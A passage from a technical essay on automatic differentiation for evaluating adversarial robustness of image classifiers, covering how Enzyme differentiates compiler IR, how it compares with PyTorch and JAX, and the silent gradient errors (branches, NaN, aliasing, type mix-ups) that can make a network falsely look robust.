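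Enzyme's *type analysis* determines which case applies. It starts from type annotations that the language's compiler leaves in the IR, then applies rules repeatedly until they yield nothing new. For instance, if an instruction reads a 64-bit number through a pointer, the pointer must point to a 64-bit number, which may determine the type of another instruction that uses the same pointer.

Next, *activity analysis* finds the instructions that can pass on a derivative, either through the value they return or through memory. The rest need no backward code. For example, a function that counts the entries of an array reads the array but returns an integer, and Enzyme treats the derivative of any integer as zero. The same rule would apply to the staircase from the first section if the programmer had written its rounding as a conversion to an integer. Enzyme would then return a slope of zero, which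 is correct but doesn't help an attacker, as in PyTorch.

Enzyme stores derivatives in *shadow memory*. It creates a second copy of each active value, initially zero, and a matching structure for each data structure. If the program allocates an array while it runs, the differentiated program also allocates a shadow array, and it delays freeing memory that the backward pass still needs. The caller supplies the shadow of the input, and Enzyme puts the gradient there. The Julia documentation for Enzyme gives the example of $(1 - x)^2 + 100(y - x^2)^2$ at the point $(1, 2)$. The caller passes in a shadow array containing $(0, 0)$, and after the call it contains $(-400, 200)$. The caller has to reset the shadow to zero before the next PGD step because Enzyme, like PyTorch, adds each new gradient to the stored one.

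With this information, Enzyme can write the backward code. Compilers divide a program into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions without a jump in the middle. For each block, Enzyme writes a reverse block that contains the backward version of each instruction, in reverse order. It then links the reverse blocks so that they run in the opposite order to the original blocks, and replaces the program's return instruction with a jump to the one that runs first.

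Some backward instructions need a value from the forward run. PyTorch saves these values, while Enzyme recomputes them by default and stores them only when recomputing is impossible or less efficient than storing them. Moses and Churavy give the example of a loop that reads ten numbers from an outside source, multiplies each by an entry of $x$ and adds up the results. The derivative of the sum with respect to each entry of $x$ is the number that multiplied it. The program cannot read the same numbers again, so Enzyme stores them in a ten-element array.

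### relu(pow(x, 3)) step by step

Moses and Churavy illustrate the whole procedure with the same function used for PyTorch above. In their IR, the function has three blocks. The entry block tests whether $x > 0$. If so, the program goes to a second block, which computes the cube, and then to the final block. Otherwise it goes straight to the final block. The final block sets the result to the cube if the program came from the second block, or to 0 if it came from the entry block, and returns it.

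The cube, the result and $x$ each get a shadow, and all three shadows start at 0. The reverse blocks then do the following.

| Reverse block | What it does | At $x = 2$ | At $x = -2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | Sets the shadow of the result to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final | Adds this to the shadow of the cube if $x > 0$ | 1 | 0 |
| Cube | Adds $3x^2$ times the cube's shadow to the shadow of $x$ | 12 | does not run |
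| Entry | Returns the shadow of $x$ | 12 | 0 |

The results match PyTorch's, but PyTorch gets them from a derivative rule defined for its relu operation. The code that Enzyme differentiates contains only a comparison and a jump, so the slope Enzyme returns at a kink comes from whichever branch the program takes there.

### Why optimising first can make the gradient faster

Moses and Churavy's main argument for working on low-level code is that the compiler has already simplified it. They use a function that divides every entry of a vector by the vector's length:

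$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{mag}(x)}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

Computing the length takes about $N$ steps. If a programmer puts the call to mag inside the loop over $i$, the program computes the same length $N$ times and takes about $N^2$ steps. An ordinary compiler will detect that the length never changes and move the call out of the loop, which reduces the total to about $N$ steps.

Suppose Enzyme differentiates the code after this move. The derivative with respect to the length is a sum of contributions from all $N$ entries. The backward code adds them up in a loop and then runs the backward version of mag once, taking about $N$ steps in total.

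If differentiation comes first, the call to mag is still inside the loop, so its backward version is too. On each iteration, the backward call receives a different contribution from the current entry. The compiler can move a call out of a loop only if the call's inputs stay the same, so the backward call has to stay. The gradient therefore takes about $N^2$ steps, even with optimisation afterwards. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $N$ is 3,072 and $N^2$ is over nine million.

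In exact arithmetic both versions give the same gradient, because adding up the contributions before or after the backward version of mag makes no difference. (The illustrative code that Moses and Churavy print has a slip. With $r$ for the length, the derivative of $x_i/r$ with respect to $r$ is $-x_i/r^2$, but the code has $-x_i^2/r$. The argument about cost is unaffected.)

To measure how much the order matters, they ran Enzyme in two ways that differed only in that order. In one, the compiler optimised the code both before and after Enzyme differentiated it. In the other, Enzyme differentiated the program before both rounds of optimisation. Optimising first was 4.5 times faster by geometric mean across seven benchmark programs. *Enzyme*, a later talk abstract by Moses, gives a figure of 4.2 for a combined suite of machine-learning and scientific programs.

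This result is a ratio of two running times, so it measures speed and doesn't show whether the gradient is correct. The seven programs tested are also unlike an image classifier. Three come from ADBench, a suite for comparing autodiff tools, and one of those is a small recurrent network. The other four are two differential equation solvers, a Fourier transform and a simulation of a chemical reaction.

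Enzyme's advantage is largest for programs that do many small calculations. Moses and Churavy also timed the gradient of a sum of ten million terms, each a power of a single number. Enzyme took 0.8 seconds, Zygote, a Julia tool that differentiates before low-level optimisation, took 24.6, and AutoGrad, another Julia tool, took 609. But most neural networks spend nearly all their time on a few large matrix products and convolutions. Stochastic Lifestyle's *Engineering Trade-Offs in Automatic Differentiation*, a blog essay by a developer of scientific software in Julia, argues that these operations take so long that the overhead of PyTorch's recording is negligible in comparison. An evaluator therefore has little reason to expect Enzyme to make an attack 4.5 times faster.

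### What Enzyme required in 2020

Enzyme needed the IR of every function it differentiated, so it could not differentiate code that a program loads while running, such as a shared library. If a program had several source files, the programmer had to turn on link-time optimisation, which keeps the IR of all the files until the compiler joins them. If a function had no IR, the programmer could write its derivative by hand and attach it to the function.

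Enzyme also had to be able to deduce the program's types, which excluded memory that holds different kinds of data at different times. Exceptions, which let a program jump out of a function when an error occurs, had to be turned off because Enzyme had no backward version of the instructions that handle them. Moses and Churavy left GPU code to future work.

### What has changed by 2026

Enzyme gained GPU support the following year. Functions that run on a GPU, called kernels, execute in thousands of parallel threads. In the backward pass, many threads may add to the same derivative at once, and some additions can be lost. *Reverse mode automatic differentiation and optimization of GPU kernels* (2021) presents Enzyme as the first tool to differentiate kernels in reverse mode without manual work. Moses reports testing Enzyme on five scientific applications with NVIDIA and AMD processors, and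 says it supports several ways of running a program in parallel across processor cores and machines.

Some derivatives still have to be written by hand. Nagai, Ohno and Tomiya (2026), in *Lattice Gauge Theory via LLVM-Level Automatic Differentiation*, used Enzyme to compute forces in a particle-physics simulation. On the GPU, Enzyme could not directly differentiate the small matrix multiplications at each point of their grid, so they wrote those derivatives themselves. The resulting forces agreed with those from an existing hand-written version to about one part in $10^9$, with no outliers, which is good evidence that the gradient was correct for this program. Enzyme's version was also faster, taking 3.4 seconds against 4.6 on an NVIDIA H100 and 163 against 196 on a single CPU thread.

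Memory can be a more serious obstacle on a GPU. *CuAD* (2026) compares its own tool for fluid-dynamics code with Enzyme and with Clad, an autodiff plug-in for C++. When a tool has to store forward values in the GPU memory heap that all threads share, running time rises by a factor of a hundred to a thousand and varies from run to run, and eventually the program fails. CuAD assumes that different pointers never lead to the same memory, which lets it safely recompute values instead of storing them. Computing its gradients takes two to six times as long as running the original kernels. The kernels came from the kind of solver that CuAD was designed for, so the comparison probably favours it, but storage would slow any tool that has to store values this way.

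The Rust compiler has an experimental autodiff feature built on Enzyme. Rust's *Current limitations* confirms that the feature differentiates optimised IR and then runs the optimiser again. It requires full link-time optimisation. When compile times grow more than fivefold, type analysis is usually the cause. The compiler checks that shadow memory has the right length only for slices, Rust's basic type for a run of values. For other types, the programmer has to ensure the length is right.

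Enzyme now supports MLIR as well as LLVM, according to its project page. MLIR is a newer compiler infrastructure in which a program can keep a matrix product as a single operation until late in compilation. Reactant, a Julia package from Enzyme's developers, builds on this. *JLIR* (2026), which describes a competing system, explains that Reactant traces a Julia program into MLIR, offers differentiation through Enzyme's MLIR version, and passes the program to XLA for optimisation. This is much closer to JAX than to Enzyme's 2020 design, because the differentiation applies to tensor operations and happens before XLA's optimisation. A statement that a gradient was "computed with Enzyme" therefore no longer identifies which form of the program was differentiated.

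### Closed GPU libraries and ordinary networks

Enzyme differentiates LLVM IR, so it cannot directly differentiate a typical image classifier, which is a PyTorch program running on an NVIDIA GPU. The Python code has no LLVM IR, and PyTorch's operators are compiled code. Many of them call NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for matrix products and cuDNN for convolutions. NVIDIA distributes both libraries as binaries, so Enzyme would have no IR for those calls.

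One way round this is to attach a derivative rule to each library call. If $C = AB$, and $\bar{C}$ stands for the derivative of the loss with respect to $C$, then

$$\bar{A} = \bar{C} B^{\top},$$

which is another matrix product that the same library can compute. The Julia documentation recommends custom rules for GPU calls of this kind. But PyTorch and JAX use the same formula, so for these operations the evaluator would have replaced one hand-written rule with another, and a bug in the library itself would affect both gradients.

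Alternatively, the evaluator can rewrite the network in C++, Rust or Julia, with explicit loops in place of the library calls. Enzyme then has IR for the whole network and derives the gradient of a matrix product from its multiplications and additions. The rewritten network would run more slowly. The Stochastic Lifestyle essay points out that once a compiler has broken a matrix product into loops, regaining the speed of a tuned library is hard, though not impossible. The network might be too slow for a full attack on thousands of images, but it would be fast enough to compare gradients at a few dozen. The evaluator would also need to copy the trained weights and check that the two networks give the same outputs, since a mistake in the rewrite would produce the gradient of a different function.

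Reactant avoids the missing IR in another way, by differentiating a matrix product while it is still one tensor operation. XLA later turns that operation into a call to cuBLASLt, part of NVIDIA's matrix library. The network runs at full library speed, but the derivative again comes from a rule for a whole tensor operation. XLA and NVIDIA's libraries then do the arithmetic, as they may for JAX.

Enzyme can also differentiate only part of a network. Moses and Churavy provide a package that compiles a C function, differentiates it with Enzyme and makes it available as a PyTorch or TensorFlow operation. If a defence cleans its input images with a C routine for which PyTorch has no derivative, an evaluator with the source code could use Enzyme for that routine and PyTorch for the rest of the network, so that the gradient reaches the input pixels.

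## Where branches, memory and types can change the gradient

When an evaluator checks PyTorch's gradient against Enzyme's, the two tools usually differentiate different versions of the same network, because the compiler optimises the code before Enzyme differentiates it. Optimisation preserves the outputs, exactly or nearly, but can change the computed gradient. Tools also differ in how they store derivatives and how they treat data other than floating-point numbers. If one of these differences makes the gradient wrong without causing an error message, the attack can fail and the network will look robust.

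### The level at which a tool differentiates

When a program calls $\sin(x)$, the math library may compute it with a polynomial or a table of stored values, and the processor then works on patterns of bits. *A taxonomy of automatic differentiation pitfalls* (Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues, 2024) describes these as levels of abstraction. Under its definition, autodiff works at a chosen level. It differentiates the operations that the program runs above that level, in the branch that the program takes, and assumes that the software evaluates those operations and their derivatives accurately enough.

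The level at which a tool differentiates can change the derivative completely. Suppose a library stores the sine at steps of 0.001 and returns the nearest entry, which is within 0.0005 of the true sine. At $x = 0.5$, a tool that differentiates the call returns $\cos(0.5)$, or about 0.88, but one that differentiates the table lookup returns 0, because a tiny change in $x$ selects the same entry. The error is much smaller if the library uses a polynomial, whose derivative is close to the cosine, or interpolates linearly between table entries, which gives nearly the right slope.

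PyTorch and JAX attach a derivative rule to the sine function itself, so their gradients don't depend on how the library computes it. Enzyme also has such a rule, but can apply it only if the code it receives still contains the call to sine. Hückelheim and colleagues warn about build systems that replace a call with the function's body before differentiation, and about older programs that contain their own approximations. They cite a case from nuclear engineering in which table lookups produced unexpected derivatives.

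Whether the zero is incorrect depends on which function the evaluator is testing. If the network itself uses the table, the zero is the correct derivative but uninformative, as with the rounding staircase. If the evaluator added the table only when rewriting the network for Enzyme, the zero is an incorrect gradient for the original network. In both cases, PGD does not move the input, and neither tool reports an error.

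Loops that stop early cause a related problem. Heron's method finds $\sqrt{a}$ by repeatedly replacing a guess $x$ with the average of $x$ and $a/x$, and stops when $x^2$ is close enough to $a$. For $a = 2$ and a first guess of 1.4142136, it stops immediately and returns the guess. The guess doesn't depend on $a$, so autodiff returns a slope of 0, although the true slope is about 0.35. Hückelheim and colleagues found that, for some starting guesses, the derivative was orders of magnitude less accurate than the value. They note that similar problems arise in deep learning, where some networks contain a layer that solves an equation by iteration. An attack that starts the solver from the solution at the previous attack step would be especially prone to this error, because the solver may need only one or two rounds. A derivative rule based on the equation itself, rather than the solver's steps,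 avoids the problem.

Hückelheim and colleagues, including Enzyme's co-creator William Moses, concede that translating a program's source code into the LLVM code that Enzyme differentiates "occasionally changes the derivatives". They don't settle whether the user, the language's compiler or the autodiff tool is responsible when this happens. In an earlier talk, *AD semantics, pitfalls, and the level of abstraction*, Hückelheim lists three possible responses: fixing cases as users report them, checking automatically, and designing compilers that take derivatives into account.

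### Three programs for the same function

Optimisation can change a derivative without changing any output. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (2023), an earlier version of the same paper, gives code for three functions that each return $x$ for every input $x$.

| Function | Code | What runs at $x = 0$ | Computed slope at $x = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | return $x$ | $x$ | 1 |
| $g$ | if $x = 0$, return 0; otherwise return $x$ | the constant 0 | 0 |
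| $h$ | if $x = 0$, return $\sin(x)$; otherwise return $x$ | $\sin(x)$ | $\cos(0) = 1$ |

The true slope is 1 for all three. Both $g$ and $h$ have a branch at 0, but only $g$ gives the wrong slope, because the formula inside its branch doesn't contain $x$.

Inside $h$'s special case, $x$ can only be 0, so an optimising compiler may replace $x$ with 0 and then $\sin(0)$ with 0. This step, called constant propagation, turns the code of $h$ into the code of $g$. A tool that differentiates $h$ before this step returns 1, and one that differentiates it afterwards returns 0.

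A strict compiler would not make this change, because floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero. It counts as equal to 0, but $\sin(-0)$ is $-0$, so the replacement would change the sign of one output. Many compilers have *fast-math* settings that allow the change by letting them ignore such details to produce faster code.

Simplification can also correct a derivative. For example, a version of $g$ could return 1 if $x = 1$ and $x$ otherwise. Eager PyTorch and Enzyme applied to unoptimised code would both fail to give the correct slope at $x = 1$. Because the special case runs only when $x$ equals 1, a compiler can replace the function with "return $x$", even without fast-math. Differentiating after that step gives the correct slope of 1.

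Another example is $\sqrt{0 \cdot x}$, the function from the second section whose slope PyTorch computes as NaN. A compiler with fast-math on can replace $0 \cdot x$ with 0 and $\sqrt{0}$ with 0, so Enzyme would then differentiate a constant and return the correct slope of 0. Without fast-math, the compiler has to keep the multiplication, since $0 \cdot x$ is NaN when $x$ is infinite.

In JAX and torch.compile, these simplifications normally come after differentiation, so they won't restore a slope that a derivative rule has already set to 0. Fast-math can still affect the gradient's arithmetic because it lets the compiler reorder multiplications. In the example from Park and colleagues, the order determined whether the result was $10^{-30}$ or 0. Fast-math may also let the compiler assume that NaN never occurs and delete the evaluator's test for it.

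Shortcuts like the one in $g$ exist in real software. Hückelheim and colleagues point to BLAS, the standard interface for matrix and vector routines, whose functions often take a faster path when a factor is 0 or 1. Suppose an evaluator rewrites a network's first layer as explicit loops and skips the multiplication when a pixel is 0. The output is unchanged, but the derivative computed for that pixel is now 0 when it should be a sum of terms that depend on the weights. Most of each MNIST image is black background, so PGD would be unable to change most of the pixels if it started from the original image. A random start adds noise to every pixel, but about half of the black pixels receive negative noise and return to exactly 0 when the attack clips the image to the valid range, so PGD still couldn't change them.

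A framework's matrix product doesn't have this fault, because its derivative rule doesn't depend on the code inside the routine. Enzyme also uses derivative rules for the most common BLAS functions. For the rest, according to Enzyme's *Frequently asked questions*, it differentiates a plain serial version of the routine and prints a warning. According to the documentation, the derivative will be correct for every BLAS function, but for these remaining functions, correctness at exact zeros depends on whether the serial version contains such a shortcut.

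### Unused branches that return NaN

The functions above lose a slope because of the branch that runs. A branch whose result the program discards can also ruin a gradient. PyTorch and JAX have an operation called `where`, which computes two alternatives for a whole tensor and then picks one for each element. A programmer might use it for $\sin(x)/x$, which approaches 1 as $x$ approaches 0 but can't be evaluated there:

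$$s(x) = \mathrm{where}(x = 0,\ 1,\ \sin(x)/x).$$

At $x = 0$ the output is 1, as intended, and the true slope is 0. The backward pass sends a derivative of 0 to the unused alternative, where the rule for division divides it by $x$, which is also 0, and produces NaN. Adding the 0 from the other alternative still gives NaN. No error message appears unless the user has turned on a check for NaN.

In eager PyTorch, an ordinary if-statement avoids this because the skipped division never enters the graph. JAX raises an error if a compiled function contains an if-statement that depends on the input's value, so JAX programmers must use `where` or a special conditional operation. The usual remedy is a second `where` that replaces the denominator with a harmless number before the division.

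In Enzyme, guarding a division with an if-statement does not always prevent NaN gradients. Compilers often turn short if-statements into LLVM's *select* instruction, which works like `where` for a single value, because jumps are slow. One of the error messages in the Enzyme documentation shows a simple if-else in Julia that the compiler has already replaced with a select. If the compiler does this to the guard, the division runs every time, and the backward pass can produce NaN as it does for `where`.

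Enzyme's documentation gives the example of $\min(1, 1/x)$, which stays at 1 as $x$ increases from 0 to 1. But at $x = 0$ Enzyme computes $1/x = \infty$, passes a derivative of 0 back to it, and multiplies that by $-1/x^2 = -\infty$, which gives NaN. The *strong zero* setting fixes this by passing on 0 whenever the incoming derivative is 0. It is off by default because the extra checks slow the program down. According to the documentation, essentially all autodiff tools may assume that intermediate values are finite.

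The effect of a NaN gradient on PGD depends on how the sign function handles NaN. If it returns 0, the step leaves the pixel unchanged. If it returns NaN, the pixel becomes NaN, and the network's outputs usually do too. The predicted label is then meaningless and may happen to differ from the correct one. A test that rejects an image when its change exceeds $\epsilon$ won't catch this, because any such comparison with NaN is false. An evaluator should therefore reject images that contain NaN before counting successes.

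### The square root at zero

Tools can also disagree because their developers chose different values for the slope at the same point. For $\sqrt{x}$ at 0, Enzyme returns 0, while PyTorch and TensorFlow return infinity.

A user named Bike raised this in a GitHub discussion about Enzyme, mainly because the extra test for 0 slowed a quick benchmark by around 40%. The developers confirmed that the rule was deliberate and that Tapenade, an older autodiff tool, has the same one. At first they couldn't remember the reason, but they then found cases where zero gives the expected answer and infinity leads to NaN. Another participant, who co-wrote *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*, pointed out that no choice of values at such points can prevent autodiff from sometimes being silently wrong.

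For an attack, neither choice is always better. If a network takes the square root of a pixel that is exactly 0, the infinite slope has a usable sign, and PGD will move the pixel. Enzyme's 0 would leave it in place. But suppose that the attack penalises the Euclidean length of its own change,

$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2},$$

and starts from $\delta = 0$. The derivative of each square is $2\delta_i = 0$, so an evaluator who writes this formula out in PyTorch gets $\infty \cdot 0$, which is NaN for every pixel. Enzyme's rule gives 0, which is a reasonable value at the bottom of a cone, and the rest of the loss then determines the first step. An evaluator who compares the two tools at this point would find a disagreement, but it would reflect their conventions and say nothing about whether the network masks its gradients.

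### Bugs in the handling of branches

The cases so far occur when the tools work as intended. Compiler-level autodiff also has bugs, because it must reverse every path a program could take, while eager PyTorch records only the path the program takes when it runs.

minansys, in *Enzyme miscompiles nested branch with outer*, reports a program with one if-statement inside another. The outer one depends on a switch called `fan`, and the inner one on a quantity computed from the inputs, such as whether a radius is positive. The program ran correctly when the source code fixed `fan` as true or false. When the program set `fan` while running, it crashed, and the result for false was also wrong. The report's explanation is that Enzyme saves the result of the inner test for use in the backward pass. If `fan` is false, the inner test never runs, and the backward pass reads memory that nobody has filled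 in. This would also explain why fixing `fan` helped, since the compiler could then remove the outer branch before Enzyme ran. But minansys obtained this explanation, and a proposed fix, from ChatGPT, so the mechanism is less certain than the symptoms.

Swift, Apple's programming language, has its own autodiff, which works on an intermediate language that the compiler produces before LLVM's. The bug report *[AutoDiff] Incorrect derivative value for some functions containing ternary operators* (2025), kovdan01 compares two versions of one function, one written with an if-statement and the other with the ternary operator, a short form of if-else that fits inside an expression. The gradient should be $(0, 0)$ whenever the first input is no larger than the second. At $(-2, 1)$, the if-statement version returned this, but the ternary version did not. According to the report's labels, the fault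 is in the step that translates source code into the intermediate language, before any optimisation.

Four months earlier, loonatick-src (2025) reported in *Ternary operator/if-expression not differentiable* that Swift 6.0.3 rejected a function with a ternary operator. That failure is less harmful, because a program that doesn't compile can't produce a misleading robustness score.

In two older Swift bugs, the error depended on details that a programmer would consider irrelevant. An early version of the autodiff mishandled loops, according to a test added to Swift. The test starts with 1 and multiplies it by $x$ twice, which gives $x^2$. At $x = 3$ the slope should be 6, with each multiplication contributing 3, but the software lost one contribution and returned 3. Starting the loop with $x$ instead of 1 avoided the bug. In the other case, from Swift's bug tracker, a derivative was correctly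 0 inside a function but became 1 when the function returned it, and adding a useless loop could cause or remove the bug.

The error in the loop would not change PGD's step, because 3 and 6 have the same sign. If several contributions had different signs, losing one could reverse the step's direction. These reports all concern small test programs, so they show that such failures happen but not how often they affect image classifiers.

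### Overwritten and disconnected memory in PyTorch

PyTorch counts the changes to each tensor, so it normally detects when a program overwrites a value needed for the backward pass. However, it does not count changes made through a tensor's `.data` attribute, which older PyTorch code often uses.

Suppose a program computes $v = \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and then $y = 3v$. PyTorch saves $v$ because the slope of the sigmoid is $v(1 - v)$. At $x = 0$, $v$ is 0.5 and the slope of $y$ is $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. If the program then sets $v$ to zero through `.data` to reuse its memory, the backward pass computes $3 \times 0 \times (1 - 0) = 0$. The output $y$ is still correct, but the gradient is wrong. PyTorch would raise an error for an ordinary in-place change, but it doesn't for one made through `.data`. JAX avoids this problem because its arrays can't be changed once created.

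Disconnected tensors are probably a more common problem in defences. Many defences clean an image with a routine from another library, which requires converting the tensor to a NumPy array, the standard array type in Python. If the tensor is part of a gradient computation, PyTorch raises an error, with a message that recommends calling `detach()` first. Calling `detach()` removes the error by cutting the tensor out of the graph.

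If the image reaches the loss only through the cleaning routine, the backward pass fails with another error, because no path leads back to the input. But if the defence also uses the original image, for instance by adding the scores from both versions, a path remains, and PyTorch returns a gradient that omits the cleaned version's contribution. Suppose raising a pixel changes the score at a rate of 1 through the original image and −3 through the cleaned one. The true slope is −2, but PyTorch returns 1, so PGD moves the pixel in the wrong direction.

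### Shadow memory and constant storage in Enzyme

Enzyme's shadow memory must have the same layout as the original data. If the program reads the seventh entry of an array, the backward code writes to the seventh entry of the shadow. In an example from the Enzyme documentation, the caller supplies an array of ten numbers with a shadow of only one. Julia checks that the two have the same type, but an array's length isn't part of its type, so the check passes. The program may then crash with a memory error, or it may keep running after writing the derivative over unrelated data.

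Sparse arrays, which store only their nonzero entries, can lose the gradient without raising an error. If a programmer creates a sparse shadow containing a single 0, Julia drops the zero and the array has no stored entries. In the documentation's example, the function is a sum, so the derivative should be 1, but the shadow is still empty after the call. The documentation recommends creating shadows with `make_zero`, a helper function that copies the layout of the original.

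The caller also has to declare which arguments are constant. This seems easy to get wrong for temporary storage, because its initial contents don't matter. One function in the documentation multiplies a buffer by $x$ five times and returns $x^5$. At $x = 1.2$ the slope should be $5 \times 1.2^4 = 10.368$. If the caller declares the buffer constant, Enzyme treats everything that passes through it as constant and returns 0.0 without an error. In an attack, this mistake could set the gradient to zero for the whole image, and PGD would never move from its starting point. The mistake is less likely in PyTorch, because writing a tracked value into an existing tensor makes PyTorch track that tensor.

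Static activity analysis can't always determine in advance whether a value is constant. Enzyme's documentation gives the example of a function that returns one of two arrays, depending on a condition, when only one of the arrays has a shadow. By default Enzyme stops with an error, because the analysis can't guarantee a correct result.

Creating a fresh shadow of zeros for the constant array can give a wrong gradient when two names refer to the same memory, which programmers call *aliasing*. Suppose the program puts the returned array into a list twice. Both entries are the same array, so changing one changes the other. If each entry gets its own fresh shadow, however, a change to one derivative won't reach the other.

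Enzyme offers a mode called *runtime activity* instead. When a value turns out to be constant, Enzyme uses the original array as its own shadow, and the code checks for this each time it reads or writes a derivative. This works correctly inside the program but makes it slightly slower. However, an evaluator who calls the program can still misread the derivative it returns. In the documentation's example, the constant array contains 3.0, and Enzyme returns 3.0 as its derivative, although the true derivative is 0. To avoid using the data as a gradient, the evaluator has to check whether the returned derivative and the returned value occupy the same memory, and treat the derivative as 0 if they do.

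### Integers and casts

Images usually come as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but programs differentiate only with respect to real or complex numbers. PyTorch raises an error if a user requests the gradient of an integer tensor. Converting to integers in the middle of a network is less safe because it may not raise an error. A defence that reduces the precision of an image can use PyTorch's rounding function, whose derivative rule returns 0, or it can convert the tensor to integers and back, which cuts the graph just as `detach()` does. Both versions compute the same step function, but PGD gets a gradient of zeros with the rounding function. With the conversion, the backward pass raises an error if no other path leads to the input.

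Enzyme converts a single integer to a floating-point number before differentiating with respect to it, according to Enzyme's *API reference*. It doesn't convert integers inside a larger structure. An image stored as integers in a structure with its width and height would therefore have a gradient of zero.

Enzyme reports such a problem for some functions but not others. In the examples on its FAQ page, squaring an integer causes an error because the output is an integer, which can't have a derivative. A function that converts the text "1.0" to a number and squares it produces no message, because its output is an ordinary floating-point number, but Enzyme returns a derivative of 0.0.

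### One 64-bit number or two 32-bit numbers

When a program copies 8 bytes, as in the previous section's example, guessing their type wrong can cause more than a small loss of precision.

Suppose the bytes hold two 32-bit pixel values, each with a stored derivative of 1. The backward pass should add 0.171875 to each derivative, giving 1.171875 for both. If the tool treats each pair of derivatives as one 64-bit number, it reads the combined bits of the two 1s as about 0.0078 and those of the two 0.171875s as about $3.7 \times 10^{-9}$. It adds these numbers and writes back the 64-bit result, whose two 32-bit halves are about −1.00006 and exactly 1. One derivative now has the wrong sign, so PGD would move that pixel the wrong way.

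The mistake would be easy to miss because it appears only when the program uses the original values in more than one place. If the stored derivatives had been 0, the usual starting value, the addition would have copied the bits unchanged and both interpretations would have given the right answer.

Frameworks avoid this problem because every tensor carries its number type. LLVM's types often don't provide enough information, according to Enzyme's *History and ecosystem*. For example, a pointer may not show what type of data it points to. If the program doesn't use the memory enough for type analysis to infer the type, Enzyme usually stops with an error.

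Rust's *enums* are particularly difficult. An enum is a value that can take one of several forms, so the same bytes may hold a floating-point number at one moment and an integer at another. An early attempt to connect Enzyme to Rust, called oxide-enzyme, worked from the optimised code that the Rust compiler produced. Its developers tried to recover the missing types from the information that compilers write for debuggers, but they couldn't support enums. Some programs also took over a thousand times longer to compile.

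The later project built Enzyme into the Rust compiler, which can pass it the types that the programmer wrote. But the project's instructions still told users to leave Enzyme's strict aliasing option off, because Enzyme would otherwise handle enums incorrectly. Strict aliasing is the assumption that a piece of memory always holds the same type of data, which is false for an enum.

*Making Enzyme AutoDiff Stable on Rust (GSoC 2025)* (2025), a contributor's account of a summer project, traces the performance problems to a mismatch in how Rust represents types. That July, KMJ-007 (2025) proposed a compiler change that attaches explicit descriptions to the code, such as "every element of this array is a 4-byte floating-point number". The first version covered only the instruction that copies memory.

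A user who meets a type error can also turn on the LooseTypes option. The Rust compiler's *autodiff* page describes it as a debugging aid that "can cause incorrect gradients". The option may get the program to compile, but before using the resulting gradient in an attack, an evaluator should check it against finite differences at inputs where the program uses the affected values more than once.

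## Tests of the differentiation software

Most of the faults in the last section produce no error message, so an evaluator has to look for them, usually by calculating the gradient a second time with another method and comparing the results. Researchers have also automated these comparisons for thousands of library functions and several compilers. Their tests show which kinds of bug exist but don't measure how often these bugs spoil an attack.

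### Finite differences and the choice of step

The central difference from the first section estimates a slope from the function's values at $x + h$ and $x - h$. The estimate has two sources of error. Truncation error arises because the function curves between the two points, and it shrinks with the square of the step. Rounding error arises because the computer stores each function value with a small error, which the division by $2h$ magnifies. For a smooth function, the total error is at most about

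$$\frac{h^2}{6}\,|f'''(x)| + \frac{u}{h}\,|f(x)|,$$

where $u$ is the relative rounding error of the function values. At best, this is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-16}$ in 64-bit arithmetic. For $f(x) = e^x$ at $x = 0$, where the true slope is 1, the formula gives these errors:

| Step $h$ | Truncation error | Rounding error, 32-bit | Rounding error, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
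| $10^{-1}$ | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-15}$ |
| $10^{-2}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-14}$ |
| $10^{-3}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-13}$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $10^{-12}$ |
| $10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ | $6 \times 10^{-3}$ | $10^{-11}$ |

The best of these steps is $10^{-2}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-5}$ in 64-bit arithmetic, and the 64-bit estimate is almost a million times more accurate. For an image classifier with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of $10^{-2}$ is large, about a third of the usual attack limit of 8/255. Many relus may pass their kinks between the two points, so the two slopes can differ even when autodiff is correct.

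An evaluator can avoid most of this noise by converting the network to 64-bit arithmetic for the test, but the conversion can hide a fault. As the first section described, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish in 32-bit arithmetic. When it does, the 64-bit copy may still return a small, correct gradient and pass the test, even though the attack on the 32-bit network makes no progress.

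Testing several step sizes is more informative than testing one. If autodiff is correct, its mismatch with a central difference falls a hundredfold each time the step shrinks tenfold, until rounding error takes over, whereas a fixed error in autodiff stops the mismatch from falling below the size of that error. Hückelheim and colleagues planted a relative error of $10^{-8}$ in a gradient, and central differences over a range of steps revealed it. The forward difference, which uses $x$ and $x + h$, cannot resolve an error that small because its best accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic is also about $10^{-8}$. *A High-Precision, Differentiable Code for Solar System Ephemerides* (2025) shows the expected pattern for a program that fits orbits. The two methods converged as the step shrank, and for some parameters the mismatch rose again slightly at the smallest steps.

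The function values used in a finite-difference check must come from the network under test, not from a copy made for differentiation. *GRADSOLVE* (2026) describes a differential equation solver that records its steps and differentiates a replay of them. Finite differences of the replay can confirm only that autodiff handled the replay correctly, so the paper also compares the gradient with finite differences of a separate, more accurate solution. Likewise, an evaluator who has rewritten a network for Enzyme should take the function values from the original network.

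A large mismatch doesn't necessarily affect PGD. *CuAD* used 32-bit finite differences to build the system of equations behind a fluid-flow gradient. The differences were only slightly off, but solving the equations amplified the errors. On the finest grid, the final gradient was wrong by 45% or 75%, depending on the finite-difference step. Every component still had the correct sign, so an $\ell_\infty$ PGD step would have been the same. A small mismatch can be worse for an attack. With a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, a derivative of $10^{-6}$ passes the test even if autodiff returns 0 or the wrong sign.

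### The dot-product test and gradcheck

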